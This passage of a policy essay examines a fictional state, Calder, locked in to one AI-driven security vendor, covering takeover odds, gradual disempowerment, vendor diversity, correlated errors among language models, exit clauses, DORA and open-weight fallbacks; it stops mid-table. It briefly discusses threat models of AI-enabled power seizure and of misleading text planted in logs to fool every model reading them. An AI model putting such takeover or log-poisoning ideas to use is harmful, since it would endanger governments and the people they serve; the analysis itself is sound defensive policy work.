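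Some invented numbers show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that, over ten years, there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody with control of a captured government's defences wants to seize power. Suppose such a person has a 20 per cent chance of keeping the plan secret, then a 10 per cent chance of commanding enough force, and then a 25 per cent chance that resistance fails. The chance of a successful takeover is

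0.01 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.00005

or 1 in 20,000. Now suppose AI has replaced so many soldiers and officials that the last two chances both rise to 50 per cent. The result is 1 in 2,000, ten times higher, even though the security product is exactly the same. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how far AI will replace the people whose cooperation a plotter would need, and much less about cyber defence.

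### Could people lose control without a coup?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe that could happen without anyone wanting power. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people. A company needs workers and customers, and a state needs taxpayers, soldiers and civil servants. If AI did the same work better or more cheaply, institutions would need people less and have less reason to look after them.

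Each institution would have a sensible motive for adopting AI, and any that held back might fall behind its competitors. People might keep the vote and their other formal rights but have less and less power to defend them. The effects could also reinforce each other. For example, companies that no longer needed many workers could spend some of their profits on lobbying for laws that made it easier to automate the remaining jobs. At some point, people might no longer be able to reverse the process.

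Calder went through something similar on a very small scale when it let software take over much of its analysts' work. But it still depended on its people for nearly everything else, and its voters elected a governor who tried to leave the vendor. The process Kulveit and colleagues fear would require AI to replace people in most kinds of work, and SOC work is a tiny part of that.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument has weaknesses even on that larger scale. People would still own the companies and hold public office, and they could use AI themselves to understand what was happening and oppose it. Democracies also support many people whose work they do not need, such as pensioners, but pensioners vote in societies that still depend on their children's labour. Governments that live on oil revenue and need little tax are often less responsive to their citizens, although researchers disagree about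 how much of this is due to oil. The incentives the paper describes are real, but it is much less certain that people would fail to respond.

### The more likely harms

The most likely harms to a captured government are smaller and can happen without anyone plotting them. Any complex product will sometimes fail, and a government that cannot overrule it will take longer to recover. In an emergency service such as Calder's call centres, the delay could kill people.

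High prices are even more likely. The price rise at Calder's renewal took about 13 per cent of its cybersecurity budget, leaving less for other protections, such as training staff or replacing old computers.

Coercive bargaining would be more serious. A month before the contract expires, a vendor might warn that it cannot promise to continue the service unless the state drops an audit or gives up a legal claim. A foreign government could put similar pressure on a vendor's customers. Since the June 2026 order, an allied government that relies on an American AI model has known that it could lose access in an afternoon. It might hesitate to impose a new tax on American technology companies, even if Washington never made a threat. There is no evidence that the order was meant to have this effect, and such influence would be difficult to prove because the government might simply never propose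 the tax. Customers can also pressure vendors, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

Even a rare disaster can matter as much as these everyday costs. If a takeover would do $100 billion of damage, a 1 in 20,000 chance over ten years has an expected cost of $500,000 a year, well below the $2 million that Calder loses to higher prices. At 1 in 2,000, the expected cost is $5 million a year, well above that loss. Nobody knows which of these odds is closer to the truth, or whether either is close. But the price rise alone could have justified Calder keeping its own logs and hiring two more analysts, without any estimate of the chance of a takeover.

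## Would several vendors be safer than one?

Calder bought one security product for the whole state instead of approving three. Whether three would have been safer depends on the type of danger. An arrangement that limits the damage from a faulty update may not make it any easier for the state to leave a vendor.

### The case for one integrated product

If Calder protected its email, laptops and servers with products from three vendors, each product might record one slightly odd event during an attack, and none might raise an alarm. An integrated product can connect the three events, lock the stolen account and isolate the laptop within seconds. It also leaves fewer machines unprotected because each vendor assumes another is covering them. Staff have only one console to learn, which may determine whether anyone uses the product properly in a county with a single IT employee.

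IBM (2025) surveyed 1,000 executives in 18 countries and reported that organisations use an average of 83 security products from 29 vendors. Those that had moved their security onto a single platform identified incidents 72 days sooner on average and contained them 84 days sooner. IBM's research institute ran the survey with Oxford Economics and published it with Palo Alto Networks, a business partner of IBM that sells such a platform, so both companies gain from the conclusion. The survey also can't show that consolidation caused the faster response, because organisations that complete such a large project may have more money or better managers.

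Palo Alto Networks' *Platformization in Action*, a collection of customer stories, reports that North Dakota's open alerts fell from 16,000 to about 50. The drop shows that the platform and its users closed the alerts, but not whether they closed them correctly.

Independent evidence is thinner but partly supports the vendors. In 2007 the US Air Force planned to put almost identical software on its desktop computers and asked a group of experts about the risks. The workshop's report, Schneider (2008), *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, advised the Air Force to go ahead. The experts believed that attackers mostly exploited configuration errors, such as a setting an administrator had left open. A few specialists could get one standard configuration right, whereas a varied network would almost certainly include a misconfigured machine. The experts had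 no data on how common these errors were. They also expected attackers to turn to flaws in the shared software once the easy errors were gone, so they wanted the Air Force to add defences against such attacks.

*The guiding objective for addressing cyber risk* (Pell, Burley and Siers, 2026) discusses a more recent study of 15 senior technology and security leaders. They said that using fewer vendors let staff develop deeper expertise, though it could also leave them dependent on the vendor's knowledge. Too many vendors produced a "Frankenstein effect" of inconsistent settings and gaps. Burley and Siers, who carried out the study, advise organisations to prepare for failure and fast recovery instead of avoiding concentration for its own sake. The study shows how these leaders see such decisions, but it cannot establish which arrangement suffers fewer attacks.

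### The case against a monoculture

A monoculture is a group of systems that run the same product and can therefore fail together. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) made the best-known argument against monocultures. Microsoft Windows then ran on nearly all personal computers, so a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) could usually exploit the same flaw in each new target. Spare computers protect an organisation against random breakdowns, but they don't help against an attack that can reach them all and exploits a flaw they share. Geer and colleagues also argued that Microsoft deliberately made its products hard to separate, which kept customers from leaving. They proposed that no operating system run on more than half of the computers in a government or a critical industry.

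Commercial interests are as visible in the case for several vendors as in IBM's survey. The report's publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), was a trade group that many considered an adversary of Microsoft, according to Datamation. CCIA (2024) also published an industry letter urging federal agencies to use several vendors.

Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, later found three flaws in its argument. *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010) points out that computers with the same operating system still have different firewalls, settings and updates. The Storm worm, for example, infected at most 10 million of its more than a billion possible victims. Diversity is also expensive and requires expertise, and one system locked down by experts is far safer than two configured by less skilled staff. Finally, two products provide very little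 diversity, and an attacker can choose the weaker one.

A column in Communications of the ACM lists four conditions under which diversity makes a system more reliable. The system must be able to work with one part missing, one part's failure must not make another's more likely, the parts must differ deeply in design, and they must work well together. Two water pumps of different makes can meet all four, but Calder's counties may not meet even the first. If one county's dispatch computers fail, working computers in the next county help only if the dispatchers there can take the calls.

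These criticisms are mostly about operating systems and apply less well to an EDR product. Different firewalls and settings saved many computers from Storm, but they would not stop a faulty update, because every customer lets the vendor's updates through. That is how CrowdStrike's mistake in 2024 reached so many machines in a day. *The Cyber Monoculture Risk* (Rosenzweig, 2021) argues that the risk is manageable for most systems but a matter of national security for government systems.

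The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a US policy group, explored the question in a 2024 exercise with two fictional federal agencies. Its coordinator, Ari Schwartz, wrote in Federal News Network that the agency that used more of one vendor's technology suffered much more damage. But the attackers started with stolen keys to that vendor's login system, which made this result very likely. If they had stolen keys from a company that only the other agency used, the result might have been reversed. CrowdStrike's *Next Steps for Ecosystem Level Cybersecurity* also acknowledges that this was only one scenario, although CrowdStrike took part in the exercise and competes with Microsoft.

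Nobody has agreed how to measure a monoculture, or how much reliance on one vendor is too much, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Risks Associated with IT Monoculture Needs Further Examination*. After another exercise in 2025, the Center was still asking for a common definition and measure.

### How much does a second product catch?

Suppose Calder runs two products that each miss 10 per cent of attacks. If their errors are independent, both miss only 1 per cent (0.10 × 0.10), so out of 1,000 attacks, 10 get through instead of 100. If they miss exactly the same attacks, 100 still get through and the second product is useless. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for AI that writes software and AI that checks it, which also works for two detectors:

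chance that both miss = (chance that the first misses) × (chance that the second misses) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the products tend to miss the same attacks. This can happen even if the two vendors have nothing in common, because some attacks are hard for any product to detect. Suppose 80 per cent of attacks are easy and both products always catch them, while each product independently misses half of the rest. Each product then misses 10 per cent of all attacks. Both miss a quarter of the hard attacks, or 5 per cent of all attacks, which is five times the 1 per cent expected if their errors were independent across all attacks.

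A second product also raises its own false alarms. If either product can isolate a computer by itself, Calder suffers the false alarms of both. If the state requires both to detect an attack before acting, mistaken isolations become rarer, but an attack that either product misses is not stopped. The pair would then fail to act on 19 per cent of attacks if their errors are independent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), almost twice the 10 per cent that one product alone would miss.

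Antivirus products from different vendors have missed much of the same malware. In *Malicious Behavior Detection using Windows Audit Logs* (2015), McAfee's product caught 95 per cent of a set of malicious programs and Symantec's caught 90 per cent. Together they caught 96 per cent, but they would have caught 99.5 per cent if their errors had been independent. Adding Kaspersky's product raised the total to 98 per cent. The researchers' own detector, which used Windows logs of what programs did, caught about 80 per cent of the malware that all three products missed. These figures are old, and the vendors may have disagreed about what counted as malware. Still, the results suggest that a product that examines different evidence can add more than a similar product from another company.

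### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. So although better models miss less, a second one may catch a smaller share of what the first misses.

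Voting does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting could not identify which model was right.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, had seven models make trading decisions in 64 simulated situations. They looked at the part of each decision that the gap between a share's price and its true value did not explain. More capable models were more alike in this respect, and sharing a developer made no significant difference, although Kim and colleagues had found that it did. If each model's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between models is ρ, the variance of the average error of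 *N* models is

(1 − ρ)σ² / *N* + ρσ²

Adding models shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. In the experiment, even an unlimited number of models would have left about half of a single model's variance.

In a separate simulation, Ross and colleagues gave every trading model the same false commentary about a share's value. When only AI models were trading, the price strayed five to seven times further from the true value than it did with random traders. An attacker who planted misleading text in a state's logs might similarly fool every model that read it, though the experiment did not test this.

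Evidence from software is closer to security. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) combined several AI-written versions of the same program by having them vote on the output. When different models wrote the versions, groups of three and five gained 43 and 44 per cent of the reliability that independent errors would have added. When one model wrote every version, the figure was below 30 per cent. So using different models helps, but much less than it would if their errors were independent. Human programmers working separately also tend to make the same mistakes, but *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work showing that combining their programs can still be worthwhile.

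To benefit from using several AI models to search code for vulnerabilities, a state has to investigate an alarm even if only one model raises it, which takes more staff time. *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that each model caught some flaws that others missed. In one test in *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (2025), nine of ten models did better alone than the group did, but the group reported a flaw only if at least six models agreed, so it discarded any flaw that only one or two had found.

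Only one of these studies, *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026), had models read security logs. It tested five models and found that 350 false alarms were each raised by only one or two models, while 19 were raised by four or more. Asking a second model to confirm an alarm could therefore save analysts a lot of work. But the study did not examine whether the models missed the same attacks, which matters more to a state that hopes a second product will catch attacks the first one misses.

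### Are two products with the same AI model diverse?

If Calder bought products from two vendors that both used Anthropic's Mythos 5, it would have two endpoint agents, two update channels and two consoles. A faulty update from one vendor would not affect computers that ran only the other's product. But the shared model might lead both products to dismiss the same attack, and an order like the one of June 2026 could disable the AI in both at the same time.

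Ghanem argues that two completely independent companies can sell products with the same blind spots because they license the same model. Products with different models may also share some blind spots, since AI developers train on much of the same public data. A tool that follows fixed rules is less likely to share them, at least for the kinds of attack its rules cover. A buyer may not know which model a product contains, and the vendor could change it in an update.

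Calder could measure the overlap by staging the same attacks against both products. It would then divide the share of attacks that both missed by the share that both would miss if their errors were independent. For the McAfee and Symantec figures, the result is 8 (4 per cent divided by 0.5 per cent). A result near 1 would mean the second product adds about as much protection as its accuracy suggests.

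### Four designs for Calder

Calder could use one vendor everywhere, give different agencies different vendors, run two vendors' products on every computer, or use one vendor and keep another in reserve. The table uses invented numbers to compare these four designs. The second design divides the 60,000 computers equally among three vendors. In the fourth, the reserve vendor's product runs on 3,000 computers, and the state keeps its own logs and has two analysts who practise switching vendors.

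| Design | Cost per year | Attacks missed | Computers one faulty update could stop | Bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vendor everywhere | $2.4 million | 10% | 60,000 | Weak |
| Different vendors for different agencies | $3.3 million | 10% | 20,000 | Better, if agencies can move between vendors |
| Two vendors on the same computers | $4.8 million | 1% to 10% | 60,000 | Strong, because the state can drop either |
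| One vendor with a tested reserve | $3.0 million | 10% | 57,000 | Strong, if the reserve can expand in time |

The second and third designs also need more staff, which the table leaves out. *The Resilience Dilemma*, by the security company Recorded Future, roughly estimates that running several EDR products adds about 15 per cent to a 1,000-person company's overheads, and that an organisation with 100,000 endpoints would need 30 per cent more resources.

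Suppose each vendor has a 5 per cent chance per year of sending out an update that crashes every computer it reaches. With one vendor, Calder has a 5 per cent chance of losing all 60,000 computers, or an average loss of 3,000 a year. With three vendors, it has about a 14 per cent chance of at least one outage, but each stops only 20,000 computers, so the average loss is still 3,000. Using several vendors therefore makes a statewide failure much less likely but local failures more frequent. This is an improvement if counties can help each other, so Calder should give neighbouring call centres different vendors and make sure that each can take the other's calls.

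Two agents on the same computer make outages more likely, because either one can crash it. The chance of losing all 60,000 computers in a year almost doubles, to 9.75 per cent. Calder could get much of the extra detection more safely from a second vendor that monitors network traffic and installs no software on the computers. Utah gets some of the same benefit from using separate suppliers for logs and endpoints.

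Using different vendors for different agencies protects less against spies. Each vendor gives an intruder another possible way in, and the Air Force workshop warned that one compromised system can give access to others on the same network. An intruder would not need to control all 60,000 computers to get the governor's email.

### Diversity and the ability to leave

Calder may also become locked in to all three vendors, since moving 20,000 hospital and county computers to another vendor could still take years. Geer and colleagues proposed a 50 per cent limit for operating systems. If the same limit applied to EDR, Calder could meet it by splitting its computers between two vendors and still be unable to leave either.

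A tested reserve addresses this problem, but it costs Calder about $620,000 a year more than a single vendor. If it reduced the cost of switching by $5 million, the incumbent's maximum overcharge would fall by about $1.1 million a year. The reserve would then pay for itself, provided the incumbent would otherwise have charged close to the maximum. Besides signing a contract with a second vendor, Calder would have to move a few hundred computers to the reserve product every year, including some in a call centre, and run them on it for a week.

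The reserve would also show why Calder stays with its vendor. In 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that public-sector customers "don't want to switch". Ryan Triplette, who leads a campaign against restrictive software licences, replied in CyberScoop's *Microsoft’s software licensing playbook is a national security risk* that bundling had left them with no practical alternative. A state that has a working alternative and still renews probably prefers the product.

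Even with a reserve, a bad update could stop most of Calder's computers for a day. A reserve would also be little help in a dispute over an AI model that both products used, so it should use a different model or be able to work without AI. Calder's best arrangement is probably one main vendor with a tested reserve, different products in neighbouring call centres, and separate monitoring of the network. A small county could not run all this by itself and would usually be safer with one well-managed product, as long as the state kept the reserve.

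## Which rules would keep a government able to leave?

A reserve product would do Calder little good if the state could not transfer its logs and rules, or had nobody who knew how to switch. Legally, Calder could leave at any time, since US state contracts commonly end if the legislature stops funding them, but by year ten that right was of little practical use. Rules would have helped if they had given a particular official the job of preparing to leave, and the money to do it, while leaving was still cheap.

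### Before the purchase

A government normally compares bidders' prices in a tender, but it can also compare the cost of replacing each product later. Suppose vendor A charges Calder $2.4 million a year and would cost $12 million to replace. Vendor B charges $3 million a year but would cost only $5 million to replace, because it keeps logs and rules in open formats. Over five years, A is $3 million cheaper if Calder stays, and B is $4 million cheaper if Calder then leaves. B therefore has the lower expected cost if the chance of leaving is above about 43 per cent.

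B may be worth the money even if Calder expects to stay. By the switching-cost formula, lowering the cost of leaving by $7 million reduces a vendor's maximum possible overcharge by about $1.6 million a year.

The procurement officer has to do this scoring, and in some states the legislature may first have to let officials weigh more than price. The scoring takes a few weeks of staff time. The estimate is the least reliable part, because every bidder has a reason to claim that its product would be easy to leave. The state can ask each bidder to quote a fixed price for the bidder's part of a handover and hold the winner to it, but the state must still estimate the cost of its own part, such as retraining staff. The European Commission tried similar scoring on a larger scale in October 2025, when it opened a cloud tender worth up to €180 million that scored bidders on eight aspects of sovereignty,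 including their supply chains and exposure to foreign law.

Bidders should also declare which AI models their products use, who runs them, and what still works if a model becomes unavailable. That can happen quickly. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) reports that Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one of its Claude models on 30 November. A security vendor whose product relied on that model would have had 61 days to move to another. A declaration costs the state almost nothing, but it goes out of date as soon as the vendor changes models, so the contract must require a new one each time. The CISO can also ask to see the product working with its AI turned off.

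*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes making replaceability a main criterion for buying military AI. Buyers would ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. The paper is conceptual and tests no real system, but a state could ask every bidder the same question.

Federal agencies already have some duties of this kind. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, requires them to test proposed AI systems before awarding a contract, as far as practicable. It also requires contract terms against lock-in, which can cover data portability, knowledge transfer from the vendor, and clear prices. These duties apply to tenders issued since the end of September 2025 and to renewals of older contracts. The OECD's database of AI policies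 still listed the memorandum in May 2026, as *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government (OMB Memorandum M-25-22)* (2026).

M-25-22 may not cover many security products, however. It exempts national security systems and common commercial products with AI embedded in them. For the second exemption, agencies consider whether the product is widely sold and has substantial uses apart from AI. An agency could reasonably conclude that an ordinary EDR product passes both tests. A separately sold AI analyst such as Charlotte AI would be harder to exempt.

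The memorandum does not bind states, and their own contracts offer little protection. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) examined AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. It found that 77 per cent of the provisions were standard boilerplate and 3 per cent addressed cybersecurity, while some contracts ran for a decade or more. Counting provisions is a crude measure, since one good exit clause may protect a state more than fifty pages of boilerplate. But a state that signs a ten-year contract without such a clause loses the several chances to add one that it would have had when renewing shorter contracts.

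State laws on AI have often begun with inventories. Connecticut, for example, passed a law in 2023 that requires a yearly list of the AI systems its agencies use, with the name of each vendor. The Federation of American Scientists recommends adding standard contract clauses, closer review of riskier purchases, and a fact sheet from the vendor at every award and renewal. Small states could get such clauses cheaply through cooperative contracts, but a bad clause in one of these contracts would also reach every buyer.

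### What should the contract contain?

A right to export data is useful only if another product can read the data. Two open projects help with this. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework gives security logs a common structure, and Sigma is a common language for detection rules, which software can translate into the query languages of many products. Calder's contract could require the vendor to export logs in the framework's format, and Calder's analysts could write new rules in Sigma, though some rules would still depend on features that only one product has. This work might take an engineer a month or two a year. An export that works for a day's logs may fail on five years of them, so Calder should try a large export every year and load the result into another tool.

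The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers a legal right to switch providers. It probably covers the online part of an EDR product. Providers can require no more than two months' notice. They must then normally complete the switch within 30 days, or within seven months if they can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible, and must keep the service running in the meantime. The customer can extend the period once. From January 2027, providers may no longer charge for switching.

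The customer can take its own data and whatever it generated by using the service, but has no right to the provider's trade secrets. If Calder were in Europe, it could therefore take the rules its analysts wrote but might have to leave the vendor's behind. In November 2025 the Commission proposed looser duties for custom-made services under older contracts. The Act also doesn't address Calder's largest obstacle to switching, which is the work and danger of changing the software on 60,000 computers.

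US federal buyers have a newer set of terms for AI in a GSA contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026 (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its normal regulations, so GSA can use it before completing a formal rule and can also withdraw it. In *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the law firm Wiley explains that the clause applies where a large language model is a material feature of the product and handles government data. The clause overrides any conflicting terms in the vendor's standard agreement. An EDR product that relies on older kinds of machine learning would fall outside it.

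Several of its terms cover changes to a model. Before replacing one, the vendor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days if the change is major and 15 if it is minor. Agencies can run their own automated tests on the system they actually use. The vendor must also report, within seven days, any change that worsens the model's performance or weakens its safeguards. But that period starts when the vendor identifies the problem, and by then the product could have been missing attacks for weeks.

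Zava points out a larger gap when another company controls the model. The vendor then only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the replacement. Many security vendors would be in this position, because they build on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

The clause also lets the government suspend its use of a model at any time. This is easy to do with a chatbot, but a SOC that relied on the model to sort its alerts could do it only if its staff could take over the sorting. If the government ends a contract because the vendor broke the rules, the vendor may have to pay some of the cost of removing its product, but GSA capped this at 25 per cent of the affected order. On a $2.4 million order the cap is $600,000, a twentieth of what it would cost Calder to switch.

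Rollback, the right to return to an earlier version, would let a state undo a bad update without waiting for another update. M-25-22 only encourages agencies to ask for it. The vendor has to keep the old version running, which costs money, and old versions may miss new attacks. Calder could reasonably ask for 30 days of rollback on everything and use it only after a failure. The CISO would have to decide in advance who may order a rollback in the middle of the night.

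The contract should also require the vendor to keep the service running during a dispute. Federal contracts have long required this, and another standard clause can require up to 90 days of help with the move to a successor. No rival believed it could take over in 90 days, so a year at the existing price would be more realistic for Calder. The vendor would probably charge a little more for this promise, and a court might take months to enforce it. A bankrupt vendor could not keep it, and an order from the vendor's own government would override it, as happened in June 2026. Calder should therefore also require that the agents keep working for a set time, perhaps 30 days, without any connection to the vendor, and should test this on a few machines.

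Limits on remote access protect a state from the vendor's staff and from anyone who steals their passwords. The CISO can require that vendor engineers connect only when the state opens a session, that the session ends automatically, and that the state keeps a recording. The state then needs someone on call, and emergency help may arrive more slowly. Microsoft's digital escorts show how the rule can fail, because a supervisor who does not understand an engineer's commands cannot stop a harmful one. The limits also give little protection if the vendor can still send any code through the update channel. Critical machines should therefore receive updates some hours after ordinary laptops.

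### During use

In an exit drill, officials rehearse leaving the vendor. They can do a simple version as a tabletop discussion in a day, and may discover that nobody has the vendor's emergency number or knows who owns the rules. But only a live drill would have revealed that the new agent crashed on Calder's old dispatch computers.

In a live drill, Calder's staff might move 300 computers from several agencies, including a few in a call centre, to another product for a week. They would use a copy of the old logs to answer a question about a past incident, and replay recorded attacks to see whether the translated rules still raise alerts. They would also block the vendor's console on a few test machines and try to reconnect an isolated one to the network without it.

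The drill's timings are as useful as the faults it finds. If one team needs a week to move 300 computers, it would need 200 weeks, or almost four years, to move all 60,000. Ten teams could do it in 20 weeks, so Calder would learn that it needs a standing agreement with a contractor who can supply the other nine. The CISO would run the drill, which might cost $60,000 a year in trial licences and overtime. The results could easily be misleading if staff chose the newest laptops and the vendor's engineers quietly fixed whatever went wrong, so the state auditor should choose the machines. The legislature could refuse any renewal longer than a year until the state passes the drill.

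Drills need people who can run them, such as the two analysts that Calder's CISO wanted to keep. Apart from a budget cut, the state is most likely to lose them to everyday work, because the SOC is always busy. The vendor might also hire them. The legislature can fund the posts separately and define the job as keeping the state able to operate and replace the product.

The government also needs a budget line for independent logs. It needs a copy of the vendor's records, as well as records from another source, such as network equipment or the login system, to catch what the product misses. Staff must be able to read the copy without the vendor's software.

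The state should keep the power to approve any action that could stop a public service. Wei and Shu argue that staff must be able to see which version of a model produced a recommendation and to reject it without breaking the rest of the system; just having a person somewhere in the process is not enough. They also argue that no serious action should follow directly from a model's output. Requiring staff approval for every laptop would be too slow, so the CISO can limit the requirement to a list of critical machines and accept some extra risk there while staff decide. The rule fails if the list is out of date, so each agency head should have to confirm it twice a year.

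### Across government

No single agency can see how much the whole government depends on one supplier. President Biden's executive order of January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) would have addressed this. It directed OMB to issue guidance within three years on the risks to essential functions from "concentration of IT vendors and services". ProPublica called this phrase a veiled reference to Washington's increased dependence on Microsoft.

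The provision lasted less than five months. In June 2025 President Trump's order *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025) replaced the whole section. OMB still has to issue guidance on critical risks, but the new text no longer mentions concentration, though OMB could choose to cover it. The guidance was not yet due, so the change did not remove a rule already in effect.

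A state can create its own register without waiting for the federal government. The CIO would list every agency's security products, the AI models and cloud services underneath them, the number of machines, and the date of the last exit drill. The register might show that Calder's counties use three EDR vendors, two of which rely on the same model. One employee could probably maintain it part-time. The register would also help an attacker, so the full version should stay confidential.

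Keeping such registers accurate is harder. When EU regulators tested them with about 1,000 financial firms in 2024, only 6.5 per cent passed all 116 data-quality checks. Half of the others failed fewer than five, so the errors were often minor. But these firms had compliance departments, which a small county does not have.

### Would Europe's rules for banks work for governments?

The trial prepared firms for the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. DORA comes closer than any of the American rules to requiring firms to be able to leave a supplier. For services that support an important function, a firm must have an exit plan and test it sufficiently. Its contract must give it the right to inspect the supplier and require the supplier to keep working for a period while the firm moves. Before signing,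 the firm must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace.

DORA also regulates the largest suppliers directly. In November 2025 European regulators named 19 companies as critical, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. That first list included no specialist security company such as CrowdStrike. The regulators can inspect a critical supplier, fine it if it refuses to cooperate, and recommend changes. If the supplier ignores them, national authorities can, as a last resort, order financial firms to stop using it. The suppliers pay fees to fund this supervision.

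States could copy the exit plans, contract terms and registers into law almost unchanged, and small counties could leave the work to the state. Direct supervision of suppliers would be much harder to copy, because Microsoft has much less reason to answer Calder than to answer a regulator that speaks for the EU's whole financial sector. US states could supervise suppliers more effectively by acting together or by relying on a federal supervisor, but no such supervisor exists.

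DORA also works because an outside authority can punish a bank that doesn't comply. When a state agency has no exit plan, the state would have to punish one of its own agencies. The nearest substitute for an outside authority is probably an elected auditor who reports to the legislature. The power to block a long contract renewal may be a stronger sanction than a fine that one public body pays to another.

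The last resort, ordering banks to leave a supplier, has the same weakness as FedRAMP's review of Microsoft's government cloud. If thousands of banks depended on one supplier, regulators would hesitate to order them all to leave. DORA also sets no limit on how much a sector may depend on one company. It is a good model for making institutions prepare, but no large supplier has yet disappeared and forced them to use their exit plans, so there is little evidence on whether the preparation would be enough.

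### Moves away from American suppliers

Some European governments have started to leave their software vendors. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein decided in 2024 to replace Microsoft's office software on about 30,000 government computers. By October 2025, after about six months of work, it had moved more than 40,000 email accounts to open-source systems. In December it reported that nearly 80 per cent of its workplaces outside the tax administration had switched to LibreOffice, a free office suite. It expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026, against a one-off cost of €9 million that year.

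On those figures, the investment would pay for itself in about seven months, although the figures probably leave out much of the time employees spent learning new software. Court staff complained about email failures during the switch, and an opposition politician doubted that everyone on the converted computers could work properly. Some specialised programs still needed Microsoft's products.

Other governments have made smaller moves. Denmark's digital ministry announced in 2025 that its staff would switch to LibreOffice. In January 2026 France said its civil servants would replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams with Visio, a state-built video service, by 2027, and estimated that this would save €1 million a year for every 100,000 users. Governments can reverse such moves. Munich spent about a decade moving some 15,000 computers to open-source Linux, and in 2017 its council voted to return to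 Windows.

Governments often want to be able to leave a vendor because they fear being cut off. Woodward and Rogoyski report that after the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. They compare this to satellite navigation. Europe was allied with the United States but still built its own system, Galileo, because no promise to keep GPS available could be fully credible. Galileo and the Russian and Chinese systems together cost tens of billions of dollars.

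Schleswig-Holstein's replacement of its office software shows that a state government can carry out a large migration and may even save money. Replacing an EDR product is riskier because a failure can let in ransomware, whereas a failure with office software delays someone's email, and staff can keep the old program for difficult documents. Schleswig-Holstein also gets many of its IT services from Dataport, a public company that it owns jointly with other northern German governments. A group of small US states could share specialists in leaving a vendor in the same way.

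### Open-source tools and open-weight models

Open-source software can already do much of a SOC's work. Wazuh collects logs and monitors endpoints, while Suricata and Zeek monitor network traffic. The British government's cyber agency created a free tool called Logging Made Easy for small organisations, and CISA relaunched it in 2023. No vendor can withdraw a copy that a state already runs, and another company can take over support.

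A government that switches to open-source tools loses the vendor's overnight staff and what the vendor learns from attacks on other customers. Calder could save its $2.4 million in licence fees by switching, but that would pay for only 20 analysts at $120,000 each, and they would have to maintain the software on 60,000 computers and write their own detection rules. Open-source code can also contain back doors. In 2024 an engineer discovered that a trusted volunteer had hidden one in xz, a compression tool used by many Linux systems. Outsiders could find it partly because the code was public, but by then it had reached some test versions of Linux.

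A state can use these tools to keep its own copy of the logs and to monitor the network, the two uses that would most help it leave the vendor. If the tools fail, the commercial product still protects the endpoints.

Open-weight AI models, whose weights anyone can download, offer similar protection against a withdrawn service, and the best have become quite capable. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. In a simulated 32-step takeover of a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. In a harder test of 41 software flaws, it never gained full control of the program, while the most capable closed models did in about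 20 cases.

These tests measured skill at attacking, so they are most relevant to a state that wants AI to find flaws in its own systems. The gap may be smaller for sorting routine alerts. The American models also ran without their usual safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less from them. Hardware is another obstacle, because Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. A small state would have to rent the computers or use a smaller model.

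Using a Chinese model could replace one political risk with another. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that China could restrict future releases. American rules could also limit the use of Chinese models. The first draft of GSA's AI clause, in March 2026, would have banned foreign AI components, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The June draft replaced the ban with a preference for American models. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that companies including Microsoft and Nvidia objected that this draft might still exclude open-source AI. The final version eases the rules on foreign control for models whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the weights, but not for models released with weights alone.

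For most small states, an open-weight model is better as a fallback than as a first choice. Even an older, weaker model is worth having if it can sort alerts during a dispute with the vendor, and if staff have tested it on their own alerts and know what it misses.

### A minimum that a small state could afford

Calder could stay able to leave its vendor for about $500,000 a year, or 3.3 per cent of its cybersecurity budget. Calder and the costs below are invented.

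| Measure | Who must act | Cost per year |
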